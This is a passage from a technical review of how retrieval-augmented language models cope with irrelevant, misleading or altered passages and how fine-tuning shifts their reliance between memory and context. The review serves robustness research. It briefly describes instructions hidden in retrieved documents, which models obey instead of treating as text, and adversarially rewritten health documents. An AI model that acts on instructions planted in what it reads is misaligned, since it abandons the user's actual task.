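Every model scored over 80% on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored over 90%. If an answer is right in two orders and wrong in the third, the standard deviation is 0.47 and the order score for that case is only 0.06. An order score of 90% therefore means that the order changed whether the answer was right in roughly one case in ten.

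The no-degradation rate favors models that know little, because retrieval can't spoil an answer that was already wrong. If a model answers a share m of the questions correctly from memory and retrieval spoils a share l of those answers, the rate is 1 − m × l. A small model that knows 30% of the answers and loses 40% of them would score 88%. A larger model that knows 60% and loses 25% of them would score 85%, even though it keeps a larger share of its correct answers. Cao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B was more robust than the 70B model by their combined measure, and they attribute such reversals to the larger models' greater knowledge.

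Retrieval can cause many errors even in a capable model. Mistral Large answered more questions correctly from memory than o3-mini did, but with passages it did worse than o3-mini and worse than it had from memory. Retrieval turned its correct answers into wrong ones on about 14% of the questions, while correcting its answers to others. Cao and colleagues calculate that keeping every answer that was right from memory would have added about 12 points to its accuracy. No real system could do this perfectly, since that would require knowing which answers were right.

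Cao and colleagues also tried two prompts. The first had the model answer from memory, then included that draft alongside the passages. It made every model more robust but could limit the best accuracy the model reached, a trade-off much like that of the entailment filter of Yoran and colleagues. The second had the model pick out the relevant passages before answering, and it didn't improve robustness. Cao and colleagues suspect this is because real search results are harder to sort than the artificial noise on which an earlier version of the prompt had worked.

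### When the passage is false

Models do much worse when passages contradict the truth. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested five models on three sets of questions whose context supported a wrong answer. The prompt warned the models that the context might be misleading and told them to put the correct answer first. The table averages results across these three sets. Its last two columns cover three other sets, in which the context was right.

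| Model | Memory alone | Misleading context | Misleading context, with remedy | Correct context | Correct context, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 70.3 | 17.3 | 65.7 | 84.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.8 | 30.0 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 35.6 | 58.8 | 83.7 | 79.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3 | 13.4 | 42.6 | 71.9 | 69.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.1 | 32.5 | 56.9 | 81.3 | 77.3 |

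The models had the right answer in memory most of the time, yet 57.9% of answers across all five followed the misleading context despite the warning. Qwen3 32B, the largest and newest of them, did worse than Llama 3 8B. The models come from different companies, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it gives no evidence that size solves the problem.

In a second test, Jin and colleagues instructed the models to follow the context strictly. Llama 3 8B then gave the context's answer to 99.8% of the questions in one of the three sets, whereas with the skeptical prompt it gave the true answer to only 30.2% of them. It seems much easier to increase a model's trust in a passage through prompting than to reduce it.

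The remedy adjusts the probabilities while the model is writing, without any further training. At each token, the program computes three predictions: p<sub>user</sub> from the ordinary prompt, p<sub>ctx</sub> from a prompt that demands an answer from the context, and p<sub>mem</sub> from prompts without the context. It then combines them:

p<sub>final</sub> ∝ p<sub>user</sub> × (p<sub>ctx</sub> / p<sub>mem</sub>)<sup>λ</sup>.

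A negative λ moves the answer towards memory and a positive one towards the context. Suppose the ordinary prompt gives a false name a probability of 60% and the true name 30%. The context prediction gives them 80% and 10% respectively, and the memory prediction gives them 10% and 70%. With λ = −0.5, the true name rises to about 69% and the false one falls to about 18%.

The size of λ depends on how strongly the two sources disagree, how confident each prediction is, and how reliable the favored source appears. Its sign also depends on the user's instructions. The initial trust in context is 30% with the skeptical prompt and 90% with the strict one. Before any of this, a separate check replaces the whole answer with the answer from memory if the prediction from memory strongly favors it and the prediction from the ordinary prompt doesn't favor the context's answer.

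This recovered most of the lost answers for all five models, from about 62% for Mistral 7B to 91% for Qwen3 32B. When the context was right, it lowered scores by 2.4 to 4.8 points. The models couldn't answer many of those questions from memory, so the small loss suggests that they still used the evidence. It is weaker evidence that they would do so when a fact they had learned confidently has since changed. The method also requires extra predictions for every answer, and it can't recover a fact that the model never knew.

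### Obedience to the prompt and obedience to the passage

A model can also stop giving correct answers without adopting the false ones in the retrieved passages. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, used a program to alter facts in those passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting negations. The model was a compressed Llama 3.1 8B, given three passages per question. The second column below counts only questions the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passages, and the other two count all the answers.

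| Passages altered | Correct answer lost | Planted change repeated | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The model repeated a planted change in only 15% of its answers and declined to answer far more often, so the 72% loss rate overstates how gullible it was. The prompt told it to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". When Fasolino supplied three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined in all 147 runs, even though it answered correctly 83.7% of the time with no passages and a prompt that allowed it to use memory. So the instruction, rather than a judgement about the passages, kept the model from using what it knew.

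The experiment has only 37 distinct questions, and the true figure behind the 72% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 92%. In some passages, the program couldn't find anything to alter, so the rows of the table cover somewhat different questions.

Having a true passage seems to matter more than the number of false ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested models on health questions, using documents that assessors had labeled helpful or harmful. They added adversarial documents, which a language model had made from the helpful ones by reversing claims, reframing them or inserting misleading evidence. These made the models' answers much less accurate, but the models could remain robust when helpful documents were also present. The models also resisted misinformation about COVID-19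 better than other health misinformation, which Amirshahi and colleagues suggest may come from safety training on that subject. If so, the protection did not extend to medicine in general.

### Instructions hidden in the text

Retrieved text can also mislead a model about what it should do. A document may contain an editor's note like "revise this paragraph" or a leftover label like "Output as JSON". A model asked to translate the document may obey these words instead of translating them.

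*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such cases called DistractionIF. Each example has one real instruction and a document containing three of these fragments. To pass, the model must carry out the task, keep the right format and resist all three. Qwen3 0.6B passed 65.97% of the time without visible reasoning, and the 235B version passed 37.6%. Because a single slip fails the whole example, the pass rates somewhat exaggerate the difference between the models. If the chance of resisting each fragment were independent and models failed for no other reason, the small model would resist 87% of the fragments and the large one 72%.

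Su and colleagues suggest this happens because larger models look for structure in the text and so read more into stray notes. They found that as model size increased, the models' probabilities separated the correct response from the distracted one less clearly. Reasoning before answering hurt Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters that use the whole network for every token, but it helped three larger or newer designs that use only part of the network at a time. Leading commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, generally did better than the open ones, but none resisted the fragments completely.

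Extra training still helped when Su and colleagues used GRPO with a reward for meeting the benchmark's criteria. The training raised robustness by up to 15.5% without harming the model's general ability to follow instructions.

So Ding and colleagues are probably right that newer models gain little from elaborate training against ordinary distractors. Scale has also helped with false passages when a true one is present, as in the experiments by Fang and colleagues, where false passages hurt the 70B version of Llama 2 less than the 7B version. But when the context has no true passage to contradict the false one, the model has to rely on its memory, and the results for Qwen3 32B suggest that remembering the right answer is not enough. Scale has not solved that problem, and in the Qwen3 family it made the problem of stray instructions worse.

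## Context-parametric inversion: how fine-tuning can teach a model to ignore its context

Most of the untrained models described so far trusted passages too much. Fine-tuning can also make a model trust its context less, even when the training data contains no retrieval noise. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, studied instruction tuning, which teaches a model to carry out requests by showing it requests paired with good responses. Early in this training, models relied more on their context, as one would expect, since many of the requests include a text to work from. Later in training, their reliance on context fell, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks kept rising.

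### The rise and the fall

Goyal and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, an open model built for research, on three common instruction sets called TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. Every 50 updates, they tested the model on contexts that contradict what it had learned in pretraining:

- biographies of 500 real people with the names changed, such as a life of Leonardo da Vinci that calls him Enrico Fermi, followed by a question about who painted the *Mona Lisa*
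- 400 questions about events that ChatGPT invented, such as an earthquake that makes Afghanistan move its capital from Kabul to Herat
- famous quotations that the model must finish with a given word, so that absence makes the heart grow "heavy" instead of "fonder"

They measured context reliance as the share of outputs that contained the context's answer, and counted outputs with the remembered answer separately. During training on TULU, Llama 2's context reliance rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. On the invented events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Meanwhile, the model's average score on four standard benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, kept improving. Context reliance also rose and then fell with the other models and datasets.

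A lower score isn't always worse, because a model that answers Kabul has resisted a false passage. But the quotation test gives the model an instruction rather than a false passage, and a model that writes "fonder" has failed to follow that instruction.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Context reliance on the quotation test peaked well before the model had seen all the training data once, so the decline was not ordinary overfitting. The decline also persisted when the prompt told the model to answer only from the context, and when Goyal and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA.

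The model's context reliance still rose and then fell when Goyal and colleagues removed the Alpaca examples that mention a country or a capital city, about 5% of the dataset, and tested the model on false capitals. The fall was therefore probably not caused by the model memorizing facts that the tests contradicted.

Training on only the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that include a context produced the same decline, and so did training on SQuAD, in which every passage contains the answer word for word. A shortage of examples with a context therefore doesn't seem to explain the decline.

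Whether the model needed the context did make a difference. A model that already knows which country Lionel Messi plays for doesn't need an overview of his career to answer that question, but it does need a table of invented scores to answer questions about them. Goyal and colleagues call the second kind of example context-critical. They measured how much the model needed the context by the perplexity of the correct response when the context was withheld, and removed the quarter of the examples with the lowest perplexity. When they fine-tuned models on the rest, context reliance barely fell on Alpaca and did not fall on SQuAD. The smaller amount of data probably doesn't explain this, since cutting Alpaca to the 30% of examples with a context had not prevented the decline.

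The model can also need an example's context for only the first part of the response. Suppose the request is to list the top five scorers from a country named in the context. During training, the model predicts each word of the response from the correct words before it, so after the first player's name, it can often infer the country from the response.

### A model with one attention layer

To explain the timing, Goyal and colleagues analyze a network with a single attention layer. Its input has three tokens, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital", which are the context c, the subject s and the relation r. The correct answer is the context token. The network scores the possible answers by

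z = σ<sub>c</sub> v(c) + σ<sub>s</sub> v(s) + σ<sub>r</sub> v(r),

where each σ is an attention weight and each v lists how strongly that token supports every possible answer. The model's memory is in v(s). If it learned in pretraining that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, the token "Thailand" supports the answer "Bangkok".

Attention starts out evenly split between context and subject, with none on the relation, and training changes only how the network distributes it. Under their assumptions, the gradient from one example pushes attention towards the context in proportion to

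σ<sub>c</sub> σ<sub>s</sub> (1 − p)(u<sub>c</sub> − u<sub>s</sub>),

where p is the probability of the correct answer, and u<sub>c</sub> and u<sub>s</sub> are the support it gets from the context and the subject. When the model doesn't know the fact, u<sub>c</sub> is larger and the push is towards the context. When the model has memorized it, Goyal and colleagues assume that u<sub>s</sub> is larger, so the push is towards memory. The factor 1 − p makes an example matter less once the model answers it well.

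Suppose there are 100 possible answers. The context supports the correct one with a score of 4, and memory supports it with a score of 12 if the model has memorized the fact and 0 if it hasn't. All other scores are 0. The table gives the push from one example of each kind. Negative values are pushes towards memory.

| Attention on the context | Answer only in the context | Answer also in memory | Total |
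|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.93 | −0.06 | +0.87 |
| 90% | +0.26 | −0.32 | −0.06 |

When attention is split evenly between context and memory, the model gives the known answer a probability of 97%, so that example has little error left to correct. The unknown answer gets only 7%, so its example dominates the training update and shifts attention towards the context. When 90% of attention is on the context, the unknown answer rises to 27%, but the known answer falls to 55% because the model uses less of its memory, the stronger source for that answer. The combined update then shifts attention back towards memory.

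Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen when at least half the examples are context-critical. For a suitable learning rate, the first gradient step shifts the model towards the context and the second shifts it towards memory. When the two sources disagree on a test question, the context's answer therefore becomes more likely relative to the remembered one after the first update and less likely after the second.

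The proof covers only two updates and needs a learning rate chosen to produce the effect. With small steps, attention in the example above would settle where the two pushes cancel, somewhere between 50% and 90%. It would fall back only after a step that overshot that point. So the theorem shows that the two kinds of example can push attention in opposite directions at different times, but it doesn't explain a slow decline over hundreds of updates.

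Another result in the paper may explain the decline better. If training can also change v, the model starts to memorize the answers to the context-critical examples. Once it has memorized them, it no longer needs the context to answer, and these examples begin to push it towards memory too. As training goes on, fewer examples therefore teach the model to read its context. Questions with no context, which only require recall, push the model further towards the subject.

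Llama 2's average attention to the context rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. This fits the theory, but Goyal and colleagues make no causal claim, because attention in a deep network is hard to interpret.

### Remedies and their costs

Removing the examples that don't need their context prevented most of the decline, but it lowered the standard benchmark scores. It is also impractical for many instruction-tuning datasets, which don't store the context separately from the request.

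The second remedy was to add passages with swapped answers and treat the swapped answers as correct, as Longpre and colleagues had done. When the added data equaled 10% of Alpaca's size, the model followed the altered biographies noticeably more often. It did no better on the quotations, and its accuracy on SQuAD dropped from 76% to 62%. On TULU, where the added data equaled only 1% of the dataset's size, SQuAD accuracy hardly changed, but the model followed the altered biographies only slightly more often and its reliance on context still declined.

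Goyal and colleagues also tried training only the weights that control attention, to keep the model from memorizing new facts. This helped on the invented events but not on the biographies or quotations, and it could lower benchmark scores. None of the three remedies restored context reliance in every case without drawbacks elsewhere.

### The chat template and a marker for context

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to use text that doesn't contradict its memory. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park inside a long, unrelated text and asked models to retrieve it. Most of the eight open models they tested, which had 7 to 27 billion parameters, made more errors after their developers' instruction tuning than before.

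The errors depended on the chat template, the markers that label which parts of the input are the user's and which are the assistant's. Llama 2 13B recalled 95.8% of the sentence's keywords without the template and 92.1% with it, so instruction tuning had not erased the ability to find the sentence. Wang and colleagues examined an attention head that specializes in retrieving context and found that the template reduced its attention to the user's text. Artificially increasing that attention raised recall with the template to 93.8%, but slightly lowered the model's score on reading questions that require arithmetic.

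Their explanation resembles that of Goyal and colleagues. If the model can often produce the training response without using the user's text, it learns to give less weight to text the template labels as the user's. To find the examples that do need the text, they measured how much attention a small model gave to the user's words while processing each response. By their main threshold, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, were context-dependent, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in a third dataset, WizardLM.

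They then added a special marker to these instructions during fine-tuning, so that the model could learn to read closely when it saw the marker without having to do so everywhere. At test time, they added the marker to every question. Across three models and three training sets, accuracy on SQuAD rose in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. On the hidden-sentence test, Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT gained the most, rising from 34% to 70%. GPT-4's rating of the same model's general helpfulness fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, though helpfulness rose in six of the nine cases.

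Wang and colleagues selected examples fairly crudely. They point out that whether a model needs the context depends on what it has already learned, yet they used the attention of one model with 1.1 billion parameters to choose the examples for all three models. Llama 3 8B had surely learned some answers that the smaller model could only get from the context.

### When correct documents lower accuracy

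Teaching a model the facts of a specialized field can do more obvious damage. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChipLingo*, describe a company's attempt to build an assistant for engineers who use chip-design software. They started with Qwen3 8B and continued its pretraining on over 200,000 pages of technical documentation, along with questions and answers. They then instruction-tuned the model without retrieved documents, and finally trained it with them. Another language model judged the answers, and the figures give the percentage it judged correct.

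| Stage | No documents | Correct documents | Irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5 | 31.8 | 23.1 |
| After domain pretraining | 48.2 | 42.7 | 43.0 |
| After instruction tuning | 52.1 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
| After training with documents | 59.7 | 64.8 | 57.4 |

Domain pretraining nearly doubled the model's accuracy from memory, but correct documents now lowered the score by 5.5 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to a preference for memory over retrieved text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a model that ignored the documents would have kept its 48.2%. Correct and irrelevant documents lowered the score by almost the same amount, which suggests that the extra text disrupted the model's recall and that the model got little from the contents. The domain training may have taught it to answer this kind of question only when no documents were present.

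The last stage used three versions of each question, with relevant documents, irrelevant ones, or half of the relevant ones. After this stage, correct documents raised the model's score by 5.1 points, and irrelevant ones lowered it by 2.3. The original model had gained 7.3 points from correct documents, but it had missed more questions without them. As a share of the questions each model missed without documents, the net gain was 10% for the original and 13% for the final model, so the damage was reversible.

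### How pretraining sets the balance

A model already has some balance between memory and context before any fine-tuning. To study where this balance comes from, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small networks from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university and field of study. They tested whether the network could recall these facts, whether it could read the same kind of facts from the context for people it had never seen, and which it followed when memory and context disagreed.

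When each document described a person only once, the network learned to recall facts but not to read them from its input, because there was never an earlier mention to copy. When each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about the same person, the network learned both skills, because it had to recall a fact at its first mention but could copy it at the second. However, when the context contradicted a memorized fact, this network nearly always followed the context, even if it could recall the fact with high confidence.

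Kim and colleagues next altered 1% of the facts in the first paragraph and left the second correct. Copying now occasionally gave the wrong answer, and as the network memorized more facts, it came to answer mostly from memory when memory and context conflicted. But by the end of training, it correctly copied facts about unfamiliar people only 31.5% of the time, even though it had no memory of them to use. This is probably because it had memorized everyone in its training data so well that it rarely needed to copy, and it gradually lost the ability.

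The training data also needed rare facts. When a few people appeared very often and most appeared seldom, as in real text, the network still needed context for the rare ones, and its accuracy on unfamiliar people was 84.0%. It then relied on memory for the people it had seen most and on context for those it had seen least. This behavior required repetition, a little inconsistency and uneven frequency in the data. Increasing the inconsistency by altering 10% of the facts cut accuracy on unfamiliar people to 57.4%, even with uneven frequencies.

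Kim and colleagues also tested real models before and after instruction tuning, using contexts that stated false capitals. Pythia 6.9B preferred the context in 5% of conflicts before tuning and 78% after. This increase may still be consistent with the rise and fall in context reliance that Goyal and colleagues reported, because measurements taken only before and after tuning can't detect a peak in between. Llama 2's reliance on context also ended slightly higher than it began.

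### Useless passages and answers the model already knows

These findings suggest that noisy training might teach a model to ignore good evidence. An example that pairs a useless passage with an answer the model already knows rewards answering from memory, and a model that sees enough of these examples might learn to discount passages in general. The RetRobust mixture probably contains many such examples, because Yoran and colleagues dropped the questions that GPT-3 could not answer.

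In the one-layer model, a passage that supports no answer has u<sub>c</sub> = 0. With the same numbers as before and 90% of attention on the context, the push towards memory is 1.04, compared with 0.32 when the passage contained the answer. A useless passage would therefore push the model towards relying on memory much more strongly than a redundant one would.

This is an inference, because Goyal and colleagues did not train on useless passages. Their one-layer model also cannot first judge whether a passage is relevant and then ignore only the irrelevant ones, as a full-sized network can.

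Several experiments test parts of this idea. The models that Longpre and colleagues trained on lower-ranked passages did rely on memory more often. Kim and colleagues gave small networks a short second round of training with some errors in the context, and the networks came to rely more on memory. The shift was larger when there were more errors, and for facts the networks had learned with high confidence. However, the errors were false values, not irrelevant text. But Shen and colleagues found that adding distractors to the training data had no consistent effect on the use of gold passages, and the chip-design model got better at using correct documents when trained on a mixture that included irrelevant ones. Useless passages may do little harm as long as enough other examples require the model to use the context.

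A direct test would vary how many of the training answers the model already knew while keeping the passages the same, and none of these experiments did this. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) raises the same concern about known answers in training for RAG, and adds counterfactual passages to the data as a precaution. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) provides a suitable way to measure the effect. It studies on-policy distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns from a stronger model's feedback on them. It measures the model's accuracy on a document separately from how the model responds when the decisive evidence in that document changes, and relates that response to the answer the model preferred before training, when given no document. Taking the same measurements before and after noisy training would show whether a model had stopped using the document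 when it already had an answer.

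## Context addiction: how training can make a model depend on what it is shown

Fine-tuning can also shift a model in the opposite direction, making it more dependent on its context. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) uses the term "context addiction" for cases where training with informative context improves a model's answers when useful context is available but worsens them when the context is missing or misleading.

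### Eight documents for every question

Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology from the MMLU-Pro exam. They trained on each subject separately, using 80% of its questions and keeping the rest for testing. Every training question came with eight documents. Depending on the run, none, four or all eight were on the subject and supported the correct answer. Any others came from another subject, so a law question might come with facts about health.

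Each document is a single self-contained sentence. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote exactly eight per question, and all eight together typically come to 170 to 200 tokens. Real search results are longer and messier.

In the tests, the models answered questions with eight supporting documents, eight misleading ones, or none. The misleading documents point to a plausible wrong answer without naming it. For example, one question asks which condition produces symptoms similar to anxiety, and the correct answer is hyperthyroidism. A misleading document suggests that people may mistake long-term malaise for an anxiety disorder.

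The table gives accuracy averaged over the four subjects for three of the five models. The last three columns show how many of the eight training documents were on the subject.

| Model | Documents in the test | No fine-tuning | Trained without documents | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | None | 23.4 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| 0.6B | Supporting | 60.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
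| 0.6B | Misleading | 15.3 | 26.9 | 25.6 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| 4B | None | 50.0 | 55.8 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 49.1 |
| 4B | Supporting | 82.2 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| 4B | Misleading | 34.6 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| 14B | None | 63.5 | 64.1 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 58.4 |
| 14B | Supporting | 85.4 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| 14B | Misleading | 36.9 | 43.4 | 43.0 | 30.2 | 28.5 |

Training the 14B model with eight on-subject documents instead of eight off-subject ones raised its score by 3.5 points when the test documents were supporting, but lowered it by 6.3 points when there were no documents and by 14.5 points when the documents were misleading. All five models showed the same pattern, although the 8B model lost only 1.7 points without documents, which could be due to chance.

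The models depended on documents before any of this training. Misleading documents cut the original 14B model's accuracy from 63.5% to 36.9%. Training with on-subject documents strengthened this dependence, and the other kinds of training weakened it.

The run with eight off-subject documents and no relevant ones is a form of noisy training. It raised the 14B model's accuracy with misleading documents by 6 points without harming its use of supporting ones. The 0.6B model gained 10 points with misleading documents but lost 13 with supporting ones. Training without any documents had almost the same effects on both models, so practice at answering from memory probably explains the change better than learning to recognize irrelevant text does.

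Replacing half of the on-subject documents with irrelevant ones made little difference. Every input still contained four sentences that supported the answer, so the model could still rely on finding the answer there. Each of RAAT's training inputs similarly includes a gold passage, and RAAT also made Llama 2 7B more likely to follow bad search results.

### Knowledge the model didn't store, or didn't use

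Uzunoglu and colleagues explain the pattern with a hypothesis they call the Information Abundance Paradox. If the context supplies the information a model needs, the model can reduce its training loss by using the context, so it has less need to store that information in its weights.

The smallest model's results fit this explanation well. Its score when answering from memory rose 9 points after training without documents, but didn't rise at all after training with eight on-subject documents. The 14B model ended 5 points below where it had started, which a failure to store new information can't explain. The model must have lost some of its earlier knowledge or stopped using it.

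The test questions also differed from the training questions, and a fact learned from one exam question seldom answers another. Much of the difference between the runs must therefore come from something more general, such as how well the model recalls facts it has already learned and uses them to choose between options.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether the models did badly without documents simply because the format differed from their training. They put eight off-subject documents in front of each test question. The models trained on eight on-subject documents stayed within half a point of their scores without documents. They were still 3.7 to 7.5 points behind the models trained on off-subject documents, so the missing documents alone had not caused the drop.

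This still doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the exam prompts contained no worked examples. RAAT also seemed to have lost correct answers from memory, but most of them came back when Sun and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt.

### How context can replace stored information

Uzunoglu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let τ be the task, meaning whatever a model has to know to predict well, and let W be its trained weights. I(W; τ) is the number of bits of information about the task that the weights contain. For a context of size k and a permitted average error ρ, they define

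F<sub>k</sub>(ρ) = the smallest I(W; τ) with which a model can keep its error at or below ρ.

They prove that this minimum can't rise as the context grows. If every longer context m contains the shorter context k, then

F<sub>m</sub>(ρ) ≤ F<sub>k</sub>(ρ).

The proof is that a model with the longer context can ignore the extra text and predict exactly as before, so it needs no more stored information than it did with the shorter context.

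Suppose a model must produce a three-digit binary code without errors, and all eight codes are equally likely. Without context, its weights must store all three digits, or 3 bits. If the context shows the first two digits, the weights need to store only 1 bit, and if it shows all three, they need to store none. A model that stored only the last digit would always be right when the context showed the first two, but without context it would have to guess the first two and would be right only a quarter of the time.

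A model that stored all three digits would also always answer correctly with the context, and it would still do so without it. The theorem does not determine which of these two models training will produce. It concerns only the minimum information a model needs to store, and a trained model may store far more. The inequality also allows that minimum to stay the same. Uzunoglu and colleagues present the result as showing what is possible, so the claim that real models store less depends on their experiments.

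In one of these, they trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters from scratch on books from Project Gutenberg, cutting the same text into windows of 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on language-understanding tests and on questions asked without a supporting passage peaked with windows of 2,048 tokens and declined with longer ones. The models predicted ordinary text best with windows of 8,192 tokens. When the windows of the two smallest models were filled with unrelated 512-token pieces, window length did not affect prediction. Long windows therefore had an effect only when the distant text was informative.

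The test texts were short, though, and the best window was longer for longer texts, at about 15 to 32 times the average length of a test example. Part of the decline may therefore have occurred because long windows prepare a model poorly for short inputs.

Training with examples in the context does not always make a model depend on them. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny models on four kinds of puzzle, varying the number of worked examples in the context. For operations on binary strings and on strings of letters, more examples in training made the models more vulnerable to misleading examples in the test. The number made no difference for digit arithmetic, and for a simple cipher it mattered only at the greatest length. They suggest that dependence develops when reading the examples is easier than learning the rule. Their rough measure of difficulty, the average size of the gradient,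 fell significantly only in the two puzzles where dependence grew, although four puzzles are limited evidence for such a link.

### Updating attention or feed-forward layers

Besides attention, a language model's layers contain feed-forward networks, which process each word separately. Earlier research links these networks to stored facts. If training makes a model rely on the text it is given instead of stored facts, it should change attention relatively more than the feed-forward networks.

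Uzunoglu and colleagues measured this by dividing the average gradient in the feed-forward networks by the average gradient in attention. The ratio was lower with on-subject documents than with no documents in all 20 combinations of model and subject, and 19 differences were statistically significant.

They then tested the link by fine-tuning three models with eight on-subject documents per question, updating only attention in one run and only the feed-forward networks in another. The table shows the accuracy of the attention-only model minus that of the feed-forward-only model.

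| Model | No documents | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −1.9 | +4.5 | −5.9 |
| 1.7B | −1.9 | +9.0 | −10.0 |
| 4B | −2.9 | +2.2 | −12.0 |

Updating only attention made the models better at using good documents but also easier to mislead. All six of those differences are significant. The evidence that updating only the feed-forward networks protects memory is weaker, because the difference when no documents are provided is significant only for the 4B model.

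This is better evidence than the gradients alone because the experimenters chose which layers to train. Someone fine-tuning a model for unreliable search results could also use this finding to reduce its reliance on context to some extent, by concentrating the updates in the feed-forward networks, though the model would then use good passages somewhat less well. Goyal and colleagues had tried the reverse, training only attention to increase context reliance, and it helped on only one of their three tests.

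### Training two models and switching between them

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found a similar trade-off with ordinary instruction data. Using 29,000 examples, they trained one copy of each model with relevant passages and another without. The first pair of scores is an average over eleven datasets, with passages provided during testing. The second pair is for one of those datasets, NQ Conflict, whose passages contradict common knowledge and where the passage's answer counts as correct.

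| Base model | All datasets, trained without passages | All datasets, trained with passages | NQ Conflict, trained without passages | NQ Conflict, trained with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

When the tests supplied no passages, the models trained without them did better. On seven general benchmarks, such as common-sense reasoning, the two versions of Llama 3.1 scored about the same, 68.4 when trained with passages and 68.2 when trained without. Training with passages therefore weakened factual recall but not general language ability.

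One of their comparisons supports the storage hypothesis more directly than the exam scores do. In the normal run, the model was trained to predict only the responses. Another run used the same passages and differed only in training the model to predict them too, which encouraged memorization. Llama 3.1's average with passages was lower in that run, at 55.9 instead of 61.5, but without passages it did as well as in the normal run or better.

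Including passages in the training input makes a model store less of what it is trained on, which keeps it from learning facts but can also protect its memory from errors in the training data. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write false answers and passages to support them. A model trained on only the false answers memorized them and forgot more of its original knowledge than a model that also saw the passages, presumably because the second model could get the false answers by reading.

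Lee and colleagues first tried to get the benefits of both kinds of training by mixing examples with and without passages. An even split gave the best balance among the proportions they tried. They then used two separately trained models, sending each question to one or the other depending on whether it came with a passage. Averaged over nine datasets, with and without passages, the pair scored 56.7, compared with 55.6 for the best mixed model.

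This switch checks only whether a passage is present. In a RAG system, nearly every question comes with passages, so nearly every question would go to the model that depends on context, even when the search had failed. Lee and colleagues assume reliable context and leave misleading passages to future work. But they found that the advantage of training with passages shrank as they increased the number of retrieved passages to 20, and they suspect that the extra passages distracted the model.

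### Teaching a model to follow altered passages

Some researchers want models to rely more on context. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) wanted a model to favor relevant context over its own memory, and its own memory over irrelevant context. They count a passage as relevant if it implies an answer to the question, even a false one. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), sets a different target answer for each kind of passage.

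| Passage in the training input | Target answer |
|---|---|
| Gold passage | The true answer |
| Counterfactual passage | The altered answer |
| Irrelevant passage or distractor | The model's own answer from memory before training |
| None | The model's own answer from memory before training |

In one altered passage, the Warsaw Pact dissolves at a meeting in Russia. The meeting actually took place in Hungary, but the target answer is "Russia".

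When the passage is useless, RetRobust keeps the true answer as the target, but KAFT uses the model's own answer, even if it is wrong (third row). Li and colleagues reason that training on a true answer that is in neither the passage nor the model's memory teaches the model that passages have little to do with answers. They therefore blame answers missing from the model's memory, whereas Goyal and colleagues' results with a one-layer model suggested a danger in pairing useless passages with answers the model already has in memory.

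They tested this by training without counterfactual passages and varying how many training passages failed to support their targets. The figures are the percentages of altered test passages for which the trained model gave the passage's answer, counting only questions it could answer correctly from memory.

| Training data, from most to least noisy | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| True answer as the target for every passage | 15 | 37 |
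| KAFT targets, with any passage containing the answer treated as relevant | 20 | 51 |
| KAFT targets, with a stricter test of relevance | 33 | 54 |
| The same, without TriviaQA | 52 | 69 |

Context reliance rose at every step as noise fell. The last step also removed the dataset that the test questions came from, so noise may not explain all of the increase at that step. Even so, the table is some of the clearest evidence that training on useless passages can teach a model to ignore useful ones.

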